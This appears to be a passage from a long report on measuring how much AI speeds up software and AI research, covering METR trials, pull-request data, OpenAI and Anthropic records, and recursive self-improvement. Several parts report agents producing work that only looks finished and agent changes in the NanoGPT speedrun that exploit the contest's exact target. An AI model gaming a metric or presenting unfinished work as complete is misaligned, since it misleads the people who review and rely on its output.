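The study included only sixteen developers, who reported their own working times, and people who rely heavily on AI may have been less willing to take part. Becker and colleagues also warn against applying the result to small new projects or unfamiliar code, where they think AI could well save a lot of time.

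### The February 2026 follow-up

METR ran a follow-up study with newer tools. Its *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that recent models speed developers up materially and that this kind of trial has become unreliable.

Some developers refused to take part, or kept particular jobs out of the study, because they expected AI to help and did not want to risk having to work without it. Suppose a developer has ten jobs of equal length, and AI would halve the time for five of them and make no difference to the rest. AI would save 25% of her time across all ten. If she withholds three of the five jobs that AI would speed up, the study would measure a saving of 14% on the remaining seven.

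Many developers had also begun to run several agents at once. A developer might use three agents to finish three jobs in two hours. If each job would have taken two hours by hand, the time per job looks unchanged, although she has done three times as much work.

Asking people how much AI helps them avoids both problems, but the first trial is a good reason to distrust their answers. The developers in that trial believed AI had cut their working time by 20%, when the work had actually taken 19% longer. METR (2026) cites self-reported productivity gains of around fourfold in Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview and around twofold in METR's own research, and notes that both reports urge great caution.

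### Code that passes its tests but not its reviewers

Programmers usually submit a change as a pull request, which colleagues or the project's maintainers review before merging it into the main code. In March 2026, METR reported that many fixes that pass SWE-bench's tests would not be merged.

In preliminary work on several of the projects from their 2025 trial, Becker and colleagues found that agents running Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often get the core of a job right, but typically left out important documentation, broke the project's style rules or omitted tests. Automated tests miss most of these problems, which matter to the maintainers who have to look after the code for years.

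Data on real pull requests are harder to interpret. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* reports that maintainers merged agents' pull requests faster on average than people's. This may be because agents' changes were smaller and more focused, rather than better. Pull requests from four of the five agents studied also drew more comments than people's. Merge times cover only accepted pull requests, and earlier research found that maintainers accepted agents' pull requests less often than people's.

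### A company that doubled its pull requests

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reviews the earlier acceptance studies, among others, and follows 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company paid for Cursor and Claude Code without limits on use, so He and colleagues treat its results as an upper bound on what a typical firm could expect.

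| | Before the target | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median size, lines | 35 | 61 |
| Merged | 91% | 85% |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |

The typical pull request grew, which suggests that developers didn't reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the increase.

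It is less certain how much of the doubling AI caused. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, and used coworkers' output in the same month to remove changes that affected everyone. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46% at April 2026 levels of use. Two stricter methods, which compare each new user only with people who had not yet started, give increases of about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. Those methods probably understate the effect, because they count the steep company-wide rise of early 2026 as a calendar effect rather than an effect of AI.

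AI raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022 and by 12% in older ones, though the 12% could be due to chance. This fits METR's explanation for the slowdown it found, since the developers in its study worked on projects that were ten years old on average. The gain also grew with experience, from about 1.5-fold three months after a developer started using AI to twofold after nine months. Models improved over the same period, and He and colleagues could not separate that effect from the effect of experience.

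Reverts, which undo a merged change, stayed flat as a share of the company's pull requests. In the two weeks after an AI-written change was merged, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than a new feature. These results are evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but they would miss faults that nobody had noticed yet, and fewer people were looking. Bug fixes per developer rose 2.6-fold, faster than new features, and the data cannot show whether those fixes repaired old faults or new ones that AI had introduced.

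The AI was cheap. In April 2026 the company spent $856 per developer on Claude Code, or about $19 per pull request. Reviewing the code was the bigger burden. Pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had twice as many to handle. Most of the extra reviews were approvals without a comment.

### OpenAI's records of its own research tasks

OpenAI's internal records cover work closer to AI research. Its agents' success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled to 46% between March and October 2026, but results varied widely by type of work.

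| Task or category | Success without help, % |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79 |
| Communication (all tasks) | 69 |
| Analysis (all tasks) | 58 |
| Building research infrastructure (all tasks) | 43 |
| Launching training runs | 35 |
| Writing code for running models | 25 |

The figures for whole categories come from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) and cover August to October. The other figures come from OpenAI.

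For its first report, in September, OpenAI used an AI agent rather than people to classify each session as a success or a failure, and sorted tasks by how long a person would probably need. It left out sessions whose outcome was uncertain, which can greatly affect the success rate. If 40 sessions in 100 succeed, 40 fail and 20 are unclear, the reported success rate is 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%. An AI classifier may also accept work that only looks finished, and TechRadar reports that OpenAI's agents produce such work, which then needs substantial correction.

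The September figures also counted tasks on which people had helped. In the six months before that report, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. The November report, which has the October figures, gives rates for tasks that agents completed on their own. OpenAI changed its method between the two reports, so their success rates are not directly comparable.

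Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad* (2026) reports OpenAI's caveat that some of the improvement since March may come from researchers delegating different work. If researchers split their requests evenly between monitoring training runs and writing code for running models, the rates in the table would average 52%. If three-quarters of the requests were for monitoring, the average would be 66%, even if the model had not improved. The change in work could also make the improvement look smaller than it is, because OpenAI found in September that researchers were delegating longer and higher-level tasks than before.

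Most of these are well-defined jobs within a project that a person directs. OpenAI's researchers credited people with all the core ideas they named for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released two months later, some described working out ideas in conversation with Codex, and one said an idea began to work well only after Codex suggested a change.

AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* tested how agents do when they have to direct the work themselves. The researchers took the main questions from two unpublished AI papers and gave each to an agent, with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The papers' original authors reviewed the results and rejected both. The agents proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, but abandoned them after testing them on poor or artificial data. Both agents dropped their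 most ambitious aims within a day and used less than half their budget for model calls.

There were only two cases, and the reviewers knew an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. But the failures fit METR's finding that models do worse on tasks that need judgement than on coding.

### Are real-world horizons only minutes long?

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the technology writer Ramez Naam argues that company records show that METR's chart is badly misleading about real work. He estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes in OpenAI's data and nine minutes in the data Google DeepMind published with its Gemini Argon model.

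He compares these with estimates based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's single score for each model, calculated from many benchmarks. Among the models METR has tested, the 80% horizon roughly doubles with every five points on the index. Extending that pattern to newer models gives horizons of about nine hours for OpenAI, 33 times longer than its records show, and about six hours for Google, 41 times longer than its records show.

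Part of the gap comes from this extrapolation. The longest 80% horizon Naam quotes from METR's own chart is four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview, or 15 times OpenAI's 16 minutes. A factor of 15 is probably too low, because the latest models are stronger than Mythos Preview, but a factor of 33 assumes that the pattern continues beyond the models METR measured.

The two sides also measure human time differently. METR times skilled people who are new to the code, while OpenAI's estimates probably assume someone who knows its systems. Naam acknowledges that an expert can be up to ten times faster than a newcomer but replies that his gaps are larger than that. Though he is correct, a tenfold correction would reduce the gaps to about threefold and fourfold. At one doubling every four months, agents would close those gaps in six to eight months. If experts are only three times faster on these tasks,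 the remaining gaps are 11-fold and 14-fold.

METR's tasks also come with full instructions and a program that scores the result, while a researcher may send an agent one ambiguous sentence. If one request in ten is impossible because it is unclear or a tool is broken, the agent has to succeed on 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. That halves the 80% horizon in the earlier example of METR's curve, where b = 0.693. Naam raised OpenAI's figure to allow for failures of this kind, and says that uncertainty about the adjustment does not change his overall conclusions much. A colleague given the same ambiguous sentence would sometimes fail too, so 80% is harder to reach in an office than on a benchmark.

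Researchers also choose what to delegate, which could bias the records in either direction. If they do the work themselves when they expect an agent to fail, the recorded success rates will be higher than they would be across all research. If they also do simple five-minute jobs themselves because explaining them would take as long, the short jobs they delegate will be unusually hard, and the 80% horizon will look too short.

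Naam's claim about growth is harder to explain away. He reports that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict. A rough calculation from OpenAI's published success rates points the same way. The curve that gave the 50% horizons for these tasks earlier also gives 80% horizons:

| OpenAI's internal tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
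| 50% horizon | 50 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 80% figures are extrapolations, because they are far below two hours, where the data begin. If they are roughly right, agents became much better at long tasks in those seven months but remained almost as likely to fail at short ones. METR found the same pattern with Claude Opus 4.5, whose 80% horizon was about equal to that of older models.

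Naam is therefore right that a manager should not expect a model with a 16-hour horizon to complete 16 hours of office work. But his factors of 33 and 41 probably overstate how much of the shortfall is due to the agents, because they also reflect differences in whose time is measured and how clear the instructions are.

### The expenditure horizon

Time horizons don't measure cost, and heavy use of agents is expensive. In October 2026 the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agent computing a day at list prices. METR assumes a junior AI researcher costs $150 an hour, or $1,200 for an eight-hour day.

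In July 2026 METR proposed comparing agents with people by using an agent's expenditure horizon, which is the budget at which the agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more than the person below that budget and less above it. The measure works for problems with a continuous score, such as how fast a program runs, and it counts the cost of experiments as well as labour.

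METR ran a test on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible on eight Nvidia chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contributors set 82 records and cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two.

To estimate what people's improvements cost, METR asked two leading contributors about six of their records. The six had taken about 140 hours and given a combined speedup of 9.8%, or around 14 hours for each 1%. An AI model's estimates for all the records, after METR corrected them for being too low, gave about 16 hours. At $150 an hour that is $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500. The expenditure horizon H, in dollars, is then the point at which

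agent's speedup after spending H (in %) = H / 2,500

METR started six agent runs from the March 2026 record, a training time of 85.56 seconds, and let each spend up to $10,000 over five days. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but the gains disappeared when METR repeated the measurements, so their horizons were zero. The other four runs had horizons of $600 to $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 had the longest, meaning that it had found a speedup of about 1.3% after spending $3,300. Its final speedup was about 1.5%, or just over a second, and GPT-5.5's was about 1%.

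Spending another $3,300 on the same agent would not produce another 1.3% improvement. METR compares the agent to an apple picker who can reach only the low branches, because it finds the easy improvements quickly and then has few left to find, while a person can keep going. The agents mostly adjusted numerical settings, and GPT-5.5 produced about 650 variants of its solution. Experiments accounted for 70–90% of the cost of most runs. By contrast, each of the two contributors had spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on chips across all their records, and one said the bottleneck was "ideas, not compute".

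The contest's maintainer reviewed ten changes from the two best agents and judged seven mergeable. Those seven accounted for about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's. He called GPT-5.5's faster way of loading data the "coolest one". The rejected changes included tricks that worked only near the contest's exact target, such as freezing part of the model once it had almost reached the required score.

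The horizons depend heavily on the estimate of human cost.

| Assumed human cost of a 1% speedup | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

METR thinks $2,500 is probably too low, because it leaves out much of the time contributors spent thinking and the earlier research they drew on. A higher figure would lengthen the agents' horizons, but the speedups they found would still be 1% and 1.5%. METR estimates that the labour behind all 82 records cost about $250,000, and concludes that agents working alone have had very little effect on progress in the contest.

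The result could soon be out of date. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* points out that METR did not test three newer models, Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. METR also measured agents working alone, whereas OpenAI's researchers and the developers studied by He and colleagues work with them. To measure what people and agents achieve together, METR would need to run another experiment comparing people with and without AI, and its follow-up study showed that such experiments have become hard to run.

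## How far money and computing power explain the progress

AI models improve when developers train them with more computing power or find methods that get more out of the same computing power. Money pays for both by funding chips, researchers and experiments. By 2026 it was also paying for agents that help with the research.

Researchers combine computing power and methods by multiplying them:

effective compute = training compute × algorithmic multiplier

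If a developer uses four times as much training compute, and its methods get three times as much out of each operation, effective compute rises twelvefold. AI's help is not a separate factor in this calculation because it works mainly by helping developers find better methods sooner. Estimating AI's share of the progress therefore requires estimating how fast the methods would have improved without it.

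### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A single benchmark can track progress for only a few years. Early models score near zero on it and later ones near 100%. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) joins many benchmarks into one scale, using a method that Epoch AI set out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). The method assumes that a model's score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve:

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−a × (C − D)))

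*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* sets how sharply scores rise as models improve. A fitting program finds the values of all three that best match the known scores.

Suppose a is 1 for two benchmarks. Model A scores 50% on the older one and model B scores 88%, which puts B two units above A. On the newer, harder benchmark, B scores 50% and model C scores 88%, so C is two units above B. C is therefore four units above A, even though A and C have no benchmark in common. Epoch AI rescales these units for the published index.

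The method uses no information about when a model came out or how much compute went into it, yet the capability scores rose in a roughly straight line over time. From about April 2024, the best score rose roughly twice as fast as before, according to *METR Time Horizons*.

Epoch AI tested for such accelerations by fitting different curves to past data and checking how well each predicted results left out of the fit. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures: the ECI, METR's 50% time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks. Reasoning models seem to have driven the acceleration. Their gains came partly from better training and partly from extra inference compute, so neither methods nor compute alone fully explains the 2024 acceleration.

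### Time horizons and the growth of compute

*METR Time Horizons* attributes AI progress largely to the growing number of chips companies buy, and argues that this growth can last only a few more years. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how a slowdown would affect METR's time horizons.

They start from effective compute. In their model, the time horizon is a power of effective compute, which gives

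growth of horizon = 0.454 × (growth of training compute + growth of algorithmic multiplier)

The growth rates here are yearly changes in the natural logarithm. The 0.454 means that doubling training compute, with the methods unchanged, multiplies the horizon by 2^0.454, or about 1.37.

Their next assumption is that better methods come from experiments, which also need compute. Each improvement makes the next one harder to find, so a fixed amount of experimental compute would bring slower and slower progress. Methods can keep improving at a steady rate only if experimental compute keeps growing. If training and experiments each take a constant share of a company's research compute, the result is

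future horizon growth = past horizon growth × (future compute growth / past compute growth)

In this model, when compute growth halves, horizon growth halves too. Slower compute growth limits both the size of training runs and the search for better methods.

To test the power law, Whitfill and colleagues compared models within two open families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models in the same family share their training methods but differ in compute. On logarithmic plots of horizon against compute, both families lay close to straight lines with the same slope. This shared slope explained about 91% of the variation within each family, and 95% after a correction for models trained on an inefficient amount of text. Whitfill and colleagues do not consider this decisive, since they had only two families and inferred most of the horizons from other benchmarks. The trends also flattened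 slightly at the top.

The forecast uses OpenAI's projections of its computing bill up to 2030, as reported in the press. Based on these, OpenAI's compute would grow at about its past rate until 2028 and more slowly after that. An agent with a 50% chance of completing month-long tasks would then arrive in 2033, instead of 2029 if the old trend continued. For an 80% chance, the delay would be seven years, because more of the progress towards that milestone would come after the slowdown.

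If the flattening in the Llama and Qwen data is real, the delays get longer. In a version of the model that allows for it, week-long horizons arrive seven years late, compared with two years in the main version.

The slowdown had not begun by 2026, when the largest technology companies raised their spending plans again, so the forecast remains untested. Kwa and colleagues expected a milder effect, with limits on compute slowing the growth of horizons "somewhat" and companies partly compensating by investing more in better methods.

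The forecast also assumes that compute, rather than researchers' time, limits the search for methods. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems doing research speed up progress without more chips. Adding human researchers to the model changes the result only slightly, with a halving of compute growth reducing horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. But that calculation is based on OpenAI's staff growing 1.6-fold a year, and agents could add research labour much faster than hiring does.

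### Why estimates of algorithmic efficiency differ so widely

Algorithmic efficiency is how much less training compute developers need each year to reach the same level of ability. Estimates run from about threefold to about sixtyfold a year. Whitfill and colleagues' formula, turned around, shows how such different numbers can come from similar data:

growth of algorithmic multiplier = (growth of horizon / 0.454) − growth of training compute

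METR's long-run doubling time of 207 days is equivalent to a continuous growth rate of 1.22 a year. Dividing this by 0.454, its ratio to the combined growth rate of training compute and methods, gives a combined rate of 2.69. Training compute grew about fourfold a year, a rate of roughly 1.43. The remaining 1.26 is equivalent to a 3.5-fold improvement in methods each year. Whitfill and colleagues' 95% confidence interval for this yearly improvement is 1.9-fold to 37-fold.

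Small changes to the slope or the doubling time change the estimate greatly, because both are in the formula's exponent. If the slope were 0.3 rather than 0.454, methods would have improved 14-fold a year. If instead the horizon doubled every 101 days, close to METR's estimates for models released since 2024, they would have improved 60-fold a year.

The higher figure probably includes more than better training methods. The slope comes from models that predate the reasoning era, so the formula counts all of reasoning models' gains from longer thinking as "methods", even though longer thinking uses more compute each time the model runs. Estimates that cover only the first stage of training exclude those gains and are lower.

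Comparing two particular models can also underestimate how fast the compute needed for a given level of performance falls. DeepSeek-V3 came out 21 months after GPT-4 and used about a sixth as much training compute, a 2.8-fold reduction per year. The reduction for equal performance would be larger, because DeepSeek-V3 was the better model.

On the 3.5-fold figure, compute and methods contributed about equally to the growth of time horizons up to 2025.

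### METR's study of Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to find out whether its progress had accelerated and whether AI was the cause. They published the results on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

Anthropic gave METR the benchmark scores of unreleased models, along with records of its training efficiency, its compute use and the cost of running its agents. METR also saw internal surveys and counts of code, and conducted about 15 interviews. Anthropic withheld a small amount of information it considered too sensitive to share even with METR. Mowshowitz quotes METR's list of the data and its main conclusions at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

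METR concluded that in October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The published evidence is mainly Anthropic's own version of the ECI, called AECI, on which its models had gained points since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

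METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Compute was still growing and improving the models. But growth at a constant rate tends to produce a steady rise in capability, so compute could explain the steeper rise only if its own growth had sped up.

METR estimated that about 80% of the acceleration came from AI use but stressed that this number was very uncertain, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. AI contributed mostly by assisting researchers, rather than through agents doing research on their own.

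That 80% is a share of the acceleration, not of all progress. If the old rate of progress is 1, the new rate is 1.9, and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, or 0.72, which is 38% of the new rate. The table also uses the equal split between compute and methods from Whitfill and colleagues' estimate, and treats AI's help before October 2025 as zero.

| Rough share of Anthropic's progress, % | Before October 2025 | October 2026 |
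|---|---|---|
| More training compute | 50 | 26 |
| Better methods, at the old pace | 50 | 26 |
| AI's help with research | 0 | 38 |
| Other causes of the acceleration | 0 | 10 |

The equal split describes the industry up to 2025 and may not fit Anthropic. AI's share also depends on how much progress sped up. It falls to 18% if progress was 1.3 times as fast as before, and rises to 53% if progress was three times as fast.

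By this estimate, more than half of Anthropic's progress in October 2026 would have happened without AI's help. Much of the 38% also depended on money, because Anthropic pays for the chips the agents run on. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but the computing used to run the agents is a separate expense.

### Redacted evidence and unreleased models

Outsiders can check very little of this. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR kept the right to disclose the redactions and whether its findings depended on them. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) points out that the missing parts include the reasons for crediting AI with most of the continuing speed-up. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but had no part in the study and has not seen the full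 version.

Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. That is a plausible reason for secrecy, but it means readers have to rely on METR's judgement for the 80% figure. METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence can be interpreted in several ways.

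The progress of Anthropic's public models is consistent with a single jump, at Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise the same rate of improvement as before. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd suggested that the jump might have come from an unusually large increase in training compute, which Anthropic could not repeat every few months.

METR's data on unreleased models are meant to distinguish a one-time jump from a lasting acceleration. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic finished training three such models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, between July and October. Including recent internal models raised the estimated acceleration to 1.9, from the 1.7 Anthropic had published.

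Model 2 adds little to the case for a continuing acceleration. Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it scored only 1.5 points higher on AECI than Claude Mythos 5, about a month's progress. He suspects that the score understates the model's abilities, which Anthropic developed for internal use without a full range of general skills. The evidence therefore probably depends heavily on Models 3 and 4, and two models can easily score above a trend for reasons that do not last.

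The estimate also depends on analytical choices. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that it ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable choices, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggested that the 1.4 figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

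METR adds that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. The index also consists of tasks with easily checked answers, so a doubling on AECI could correspond to a smaller change in the work Anthropic's researchers most need help with.

These weaknesses make a figure well below 1.9 plausible. Even the lowest alternative estimate is above 1, which still indicates an acceleration, and METR saw supporting evidence that it could not publish. It is less certain that AI caused most of the acceleration.

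### How much faster researchers would have to work

Cotra tests the size of AI's contribution from another direction, by asking how much faster researchers must work for progress to double. If compute keeps growing at its old pace, better methods have to supply all of the extra progress. Suppose compute and methods each supplied half of the old rate. Methods must then improve three times as fast:

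0.5 + (3 × 0.5) = 2

Finding those methods takes labour and experiments. Cotra assumes for simplicity that the two matter equally, so the rate of discovery rises with the square root of each. Tripling that rate without more experimental compute takes nine times as much labour. To allow for uncertainty, she estimates a four- to ninefold increase in labour, then raises this to around tenfold because researchers have already used up the easiest ideas.

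She uses "labour" to mean speed of work, as if each researcher could do ten days' work in one. Hiring ten times as many people would help less, because they would get in each other's way.

Her formula also works forwards. The table ignores the growing difficulty of finding ideas, so its last column is somewhat too high.

| Researchers work faster by | Methods improve faster by | Overall progress |
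|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1.4-fold | 1.2 times the old rate |
| 4-fold | 2-fold | 1.5 times |
| 6-fold | 2.4-fold | 1.7 times |
| 12-fold | 3.5-fold | 2.2 times |

METR's central figures are that progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and that AI accounts for 80% of the increase. These imply that AI alone raised the rate of progress to about 1.7 times its old level. For AI to have had that effect, researchers would need to be working six times as fast. Whitfill and colleagues cite an estimate that labour matters about twice as much as experimental compute at OpenAI. With that weighting, a nearly fourfold speedup would be enough.

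Anthropic's staff report gains of that size or larger. In a March 2026 survey of 130 employees, the median estimate was that Mythos Preview raised their output fourfold, according to The Decoder. Anthropic thought the true number was a little lower. By October, employees answering informal polls on the company's chat system estimated that Anthropic's best internal model raised their output about twelvefold, twice the gain they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

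METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. People answered them with little thought, and a gain for one person does not speed up a whole company by the same amount. Developers' estimates in METR's 2025 trial were also mistaken, which is another reason to doubt the polls. Cotra notes that the twelvefold figure is surprisingly close to her tenfold estimate, but both numbers are so uncertain that their agreement adds little support for either.

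Records of code are firmer evidence of activity, though not of research. Anthropic's developers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) calculates that, if each line is as good and as concise as before, coding agents alone must have made researchers more than twice as productive. Some of his colleagues at METR disagree. Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, and that in late 2025 Claude's code was somewhat worse than people's.

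Under Cotra's formula, a twofold gain would speed up overall progress only 1.2-fold, far less than the acceleration METR found. So either the gain is much larger than Kwa's minimum, or something other than AI explains more of the acceleration than METR thinks.

### Anthropic's own estimates

Anthropic has published its own figures because its safety policy includes a threshold for dramatic acceleration. As Cotra summarises it, Anthropic crosses the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. The acceleration must also be plausibly due to AI rather than to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

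| Date in 2026 | Document | Anthropic's position |
|---|---|---|
| August | Risk report, public version | Research is faster, but not yet twofold |
| August | Risk report, private version | Central estimate just below 2, and above 2 is plausible |
| September | Claude Opus 5.5 system card | Progress at least 1.5 times as fast |
| By early November | Claude Haiku 5.5 system card | 1.7 times as fast |
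| Early November | Amended share prospectus | It "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 9 November | Claude Mythos 5.2 system card | This model has not met the threshold, though this is uncertain |
| 10 November | Second amendment to the prospectus | It has met the threshold, on expected future progress |

The August figures come from Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), which compares the public wording with METR's account of the private report. In the private version, Anthropic thought its central estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. METR calculated from one of the company's leading indicators that progress was 1.97 times as fast, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

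METR also reviewed the August report in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that Anthropic's mid-July models posed a low catastrophic risk, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR as writing that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration.

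Zinner (2026) notes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the documents of 9 and 10 November can both be right. The system card concerns one released model, while the prospectus describes where Anthropic expects its research to go. Anthropic told investors that it had based its determination on expected future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. The filing therefore does not independently confirm METR's figure of 1.9.

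Anthropic's estimates moved towards METR's over three months. Newer models were arriving, so some of the shift could reflect real acceleration, but METR's review suggests that some of it came from Anthropic bringing its estimates into line with its own private numbers. McCandlish said on 5 November that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, though it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up research. He promised an analysis by Anthropic in the following weeks, including where the company stands against its threshold.

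### Can the acceleration sustain itself?

If AI speeds up research, the research produces better AI, which could speed up research further, a process called recursive self-improvement. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) models this process as a set of feedback loops. The strength of each link in a loop is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. The strength of the whole loop is the product of its elasticities.

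Take a made-up loop with a strength of 0.5. A 10% improvement in AI leads to a further 5%, then 2.5%, and so on:

total improvement = 10% / (1 − 0.5) = 20%

The loop doubles the original gain and then dies out. At a strength of 0.9, the total gain would be 100%. At 1 or above, each round is at least as large as the one before, and progress keeps accelerating without any outside push.

In a rough calculation published in September 2026, before METR's report on Anthropic, Cunningham and colleagues estimated that the loops were not yet strong enough to sustain themselves but appeared to be strengthening. METR's findings are compatible with this, because a loop can double the rate of progress and still be too weak to keep accelerating.

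AI systems could become very good at raising scores on AI research benchmarks without getting much better at other valuable work. A strong feedback loop between such narrow abilities would then look like general acceleration on an index such as AECI.

Cotra is more worried and argues that if the speed-up compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. METR saw no significant bottleneck in methods, compute or data that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. But it had changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times during the study and was not confident in that assessment.

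Kwa and colleagues had expected substantial automation of AI research once time horizons reached tens of hours. Mythos Preview's horizon was about 16 hours in May 2026, so METR found the acceleration at roughly the stage Kwa and colleagues had predicted. Other forecasters had expected less acceleration, including the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who predicted a speed-up of only 1.15- to 1.3-fold for the year, according to Mowshowitz.

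By Cotra's own argument, the acceleration could fade, because faster research uses up easy ideas sooner and AI's help has to keep increasing just to hold progress at its new rate. In the version of Whitfill and colleagues' model that includes labour, the long-run rate likewise depends on how fast labour grows, not on how much there is. If AI made researchers ten times faster and then gave no further speedup, progress would drift back towards its old rate. If it multiplied their speed by ten every year, with compute growing fourfold a year, horizons would grow about 1.7 times as fast as before. A slowdown in chip purchases would reduce that growth too, because agents need compute for experiments as much as human researchers do.

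## How fast safety research moves by comparison

About 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety in 2025, and philanthropists, governments and AI developers probably spent around $1 billion on it. That year Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft spent roughly $385 billion on data centres, chips and other long-lived assets. The time a safety project takes is a better guide than spending to whether the research can keep up.

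| Part of the field | Size | Basis of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| People at all organisations, 2025 | 1,100 | Team pages, LinkedIn and publications, then a guess |
| Safety staff at four developers, early 2026 | 373 of more than 11,000 | Search of public profiles, websites and news |
| Philanthropy, 2025 | about $550 million | Published grants and best guesses |
| British AI Security Institute, per year | £66 million (about $88 million) | Its own statement |
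| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, financial year 2026 | about $15 million | Federal budget and a loan |

### Researchers and developers' staff

The figure of 1,100 comes from *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025). Its author listed the safety organisations, looked at who worked at each and what they had published, and guessed the number of full-time staff. About 600 people did technical research, and 500 worked on policy, governance and advocacy. The figures for 2022 were 300 and 100. Technical staff therefore doubled in three years, although some of the growth came from adding organisations that the earlier list had missed.

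The true total is probably higher. The post allows Google DeepMind 30 people, and one reader thought its safety team had more than 40. Another noticed that the author had raised the figures for past years, and suggested that the current count might be 50–100% too low. (A change of method explains part of those revisions.)

Developers do not publish the size of their safety teams. The columnist Parmy Olson asked Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, to estimate them for *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, published in Mint. It found 373 people working full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, at most 3.4% of their staff. Glass.ai counted generously, including fellows on temporary contracts and people who work on protecting users' mental health. Anthropic replied that Glass.ai's figure of 119 for the company was far too low because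 people in all its main teams work on safety. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also called the estimates too low, but none of the three gave another number.

OpenAI has since reported that the workweeks its researchers documented on safety and alignment rose 77% between January and September 2026, though it did not publish the total. This was the largest absolute increase in any of its major research areas. The company hired new people, existing researchers moved over from other work, and growth picked up after July. A 77% rise in eight months means doubling about every ten months, which is much faster than the field as a whole has grown but slower than time horizons have. Some of the rise could also come from researchers documenting more of their work or describing it differently.

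### Grants and government budgets

The *AI safety funder bulletin* lists eight funders that made grants in 2025. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gave $400 million of the $550 million total. Its published AI safety grants were about $46 million in 2023. The 2025 total counts some money twice, because funders give to each other, and omits any grants that Coefficient Giving did not publish.

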